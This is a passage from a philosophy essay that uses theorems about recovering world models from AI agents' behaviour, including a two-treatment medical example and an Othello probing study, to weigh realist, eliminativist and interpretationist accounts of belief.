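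The number of questions is a further problem. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that both theorems treat the agent as a mapping from a known task or environment to a policy, and that the researcher queries this mapping with different inputs. By Nayebi's count, the number of test goals grows with the number of actions, the square of the number of states, and *n*. For 20 states, 5 actions and *n* = 50, that is about 100,000 goals. A researcher can restart a program before each goal but can't reset a person. Fifty questions about whether vandals cut the supports would make the walker suspicious, so she would no longer be in the state of mind the chatbot left her in.

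Merely watching someone reveals much less. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe an AI that recommends one of two treatments and has correctly learned what each does for ordinary patients. Now some patients start taking another drug that controls their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the AI has seen but disagree about these patients. In their example, the chances of a good result work out as follows:

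| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the other drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the other drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has seen the AI treat only ordinary patients cannot tell which model it has. If a lie about how blood pressure affects the disease replaced the AI's first model with the second, its recommendations would stay the same until a patient on the new drug arrived. A lie to a human doctor could also have no effect on the doctor's recommendations until then. This doesn't contradict Richens and Everitt, whose observer sees the agent's response to every intervention.

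### What a recovered model would prove

Suppose we somehow overcame all this and recovered a model from Anna's choices that gave the bridge a 95% chance of being safe. A realist could fairly say that something in Anna must carry the information we recovered from her choices. Similarly, Richens and colleagues note that an artificial agent's policy is a function of its internal activations, so those activations must also encode the model recovered from its behavior.

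They also say that their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows. An astronomer can work out much about the moon's orbit from a long enough table of tides, but looking up a tide in the table doesn't involve using a model of the moon. The term "world model" is also loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model.

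A realist would have to look inside a system to show that a model guides its behavior. Richens and Everitt mention a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match. This is better evidence of a state with causal powers than any pattern of choices. But Richens and colleagues warn that proving that a world model exists in this way risks circularity, because requiring the agent to respond consistently to such changes comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model.

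An eliminativist can accept every one of these theorems. A recovered model is a set of probabilities that many kinds of internal state could encode, including ones that don't obey the laws of common-sense psychology. The model need not contain a separate item for "the bridge is safe" that Anna could also hope or fear is true, or use in inferences. One of Churchland's own examples is a fielder who catches fly balls in all sorts of wind. We could perhaps extract a decent model of how balls travel from his skill, but few realists would say that he believes the equations. The theorems don't distinguish what he believes from what he can merely do.

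The theorems count somewhat against the more extreme scenarios, such as the one in which what people say about a bridge poorly predicts what they do about it. People whose choices fit together so poorly could not achieve a wide range of goals involving bridges. To the extent that people do achieve such goals, their choices must fit together roughly as they would if a single picture of the world guided them all. An eliminativist then has to explain why common-sense psychology, if false, describes that fit so well.

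The theorems are most useful to interpretationists, who take a belief to be whatever best explains or predicts behavior. Bellot and colleagues similarly define a belief as a probabilistic statement derived from an agent's model, and they use the model to represent the agent's decisions without claiming anything about its actual cognitive architecture. If Dennett's Ella met the conditions of the theorems and her two observers knew her goals, their rival accounts of what she believes would have to agree to within the margin of error. But they have seen her buy only one car, and both accounts are consistent with that purchase.
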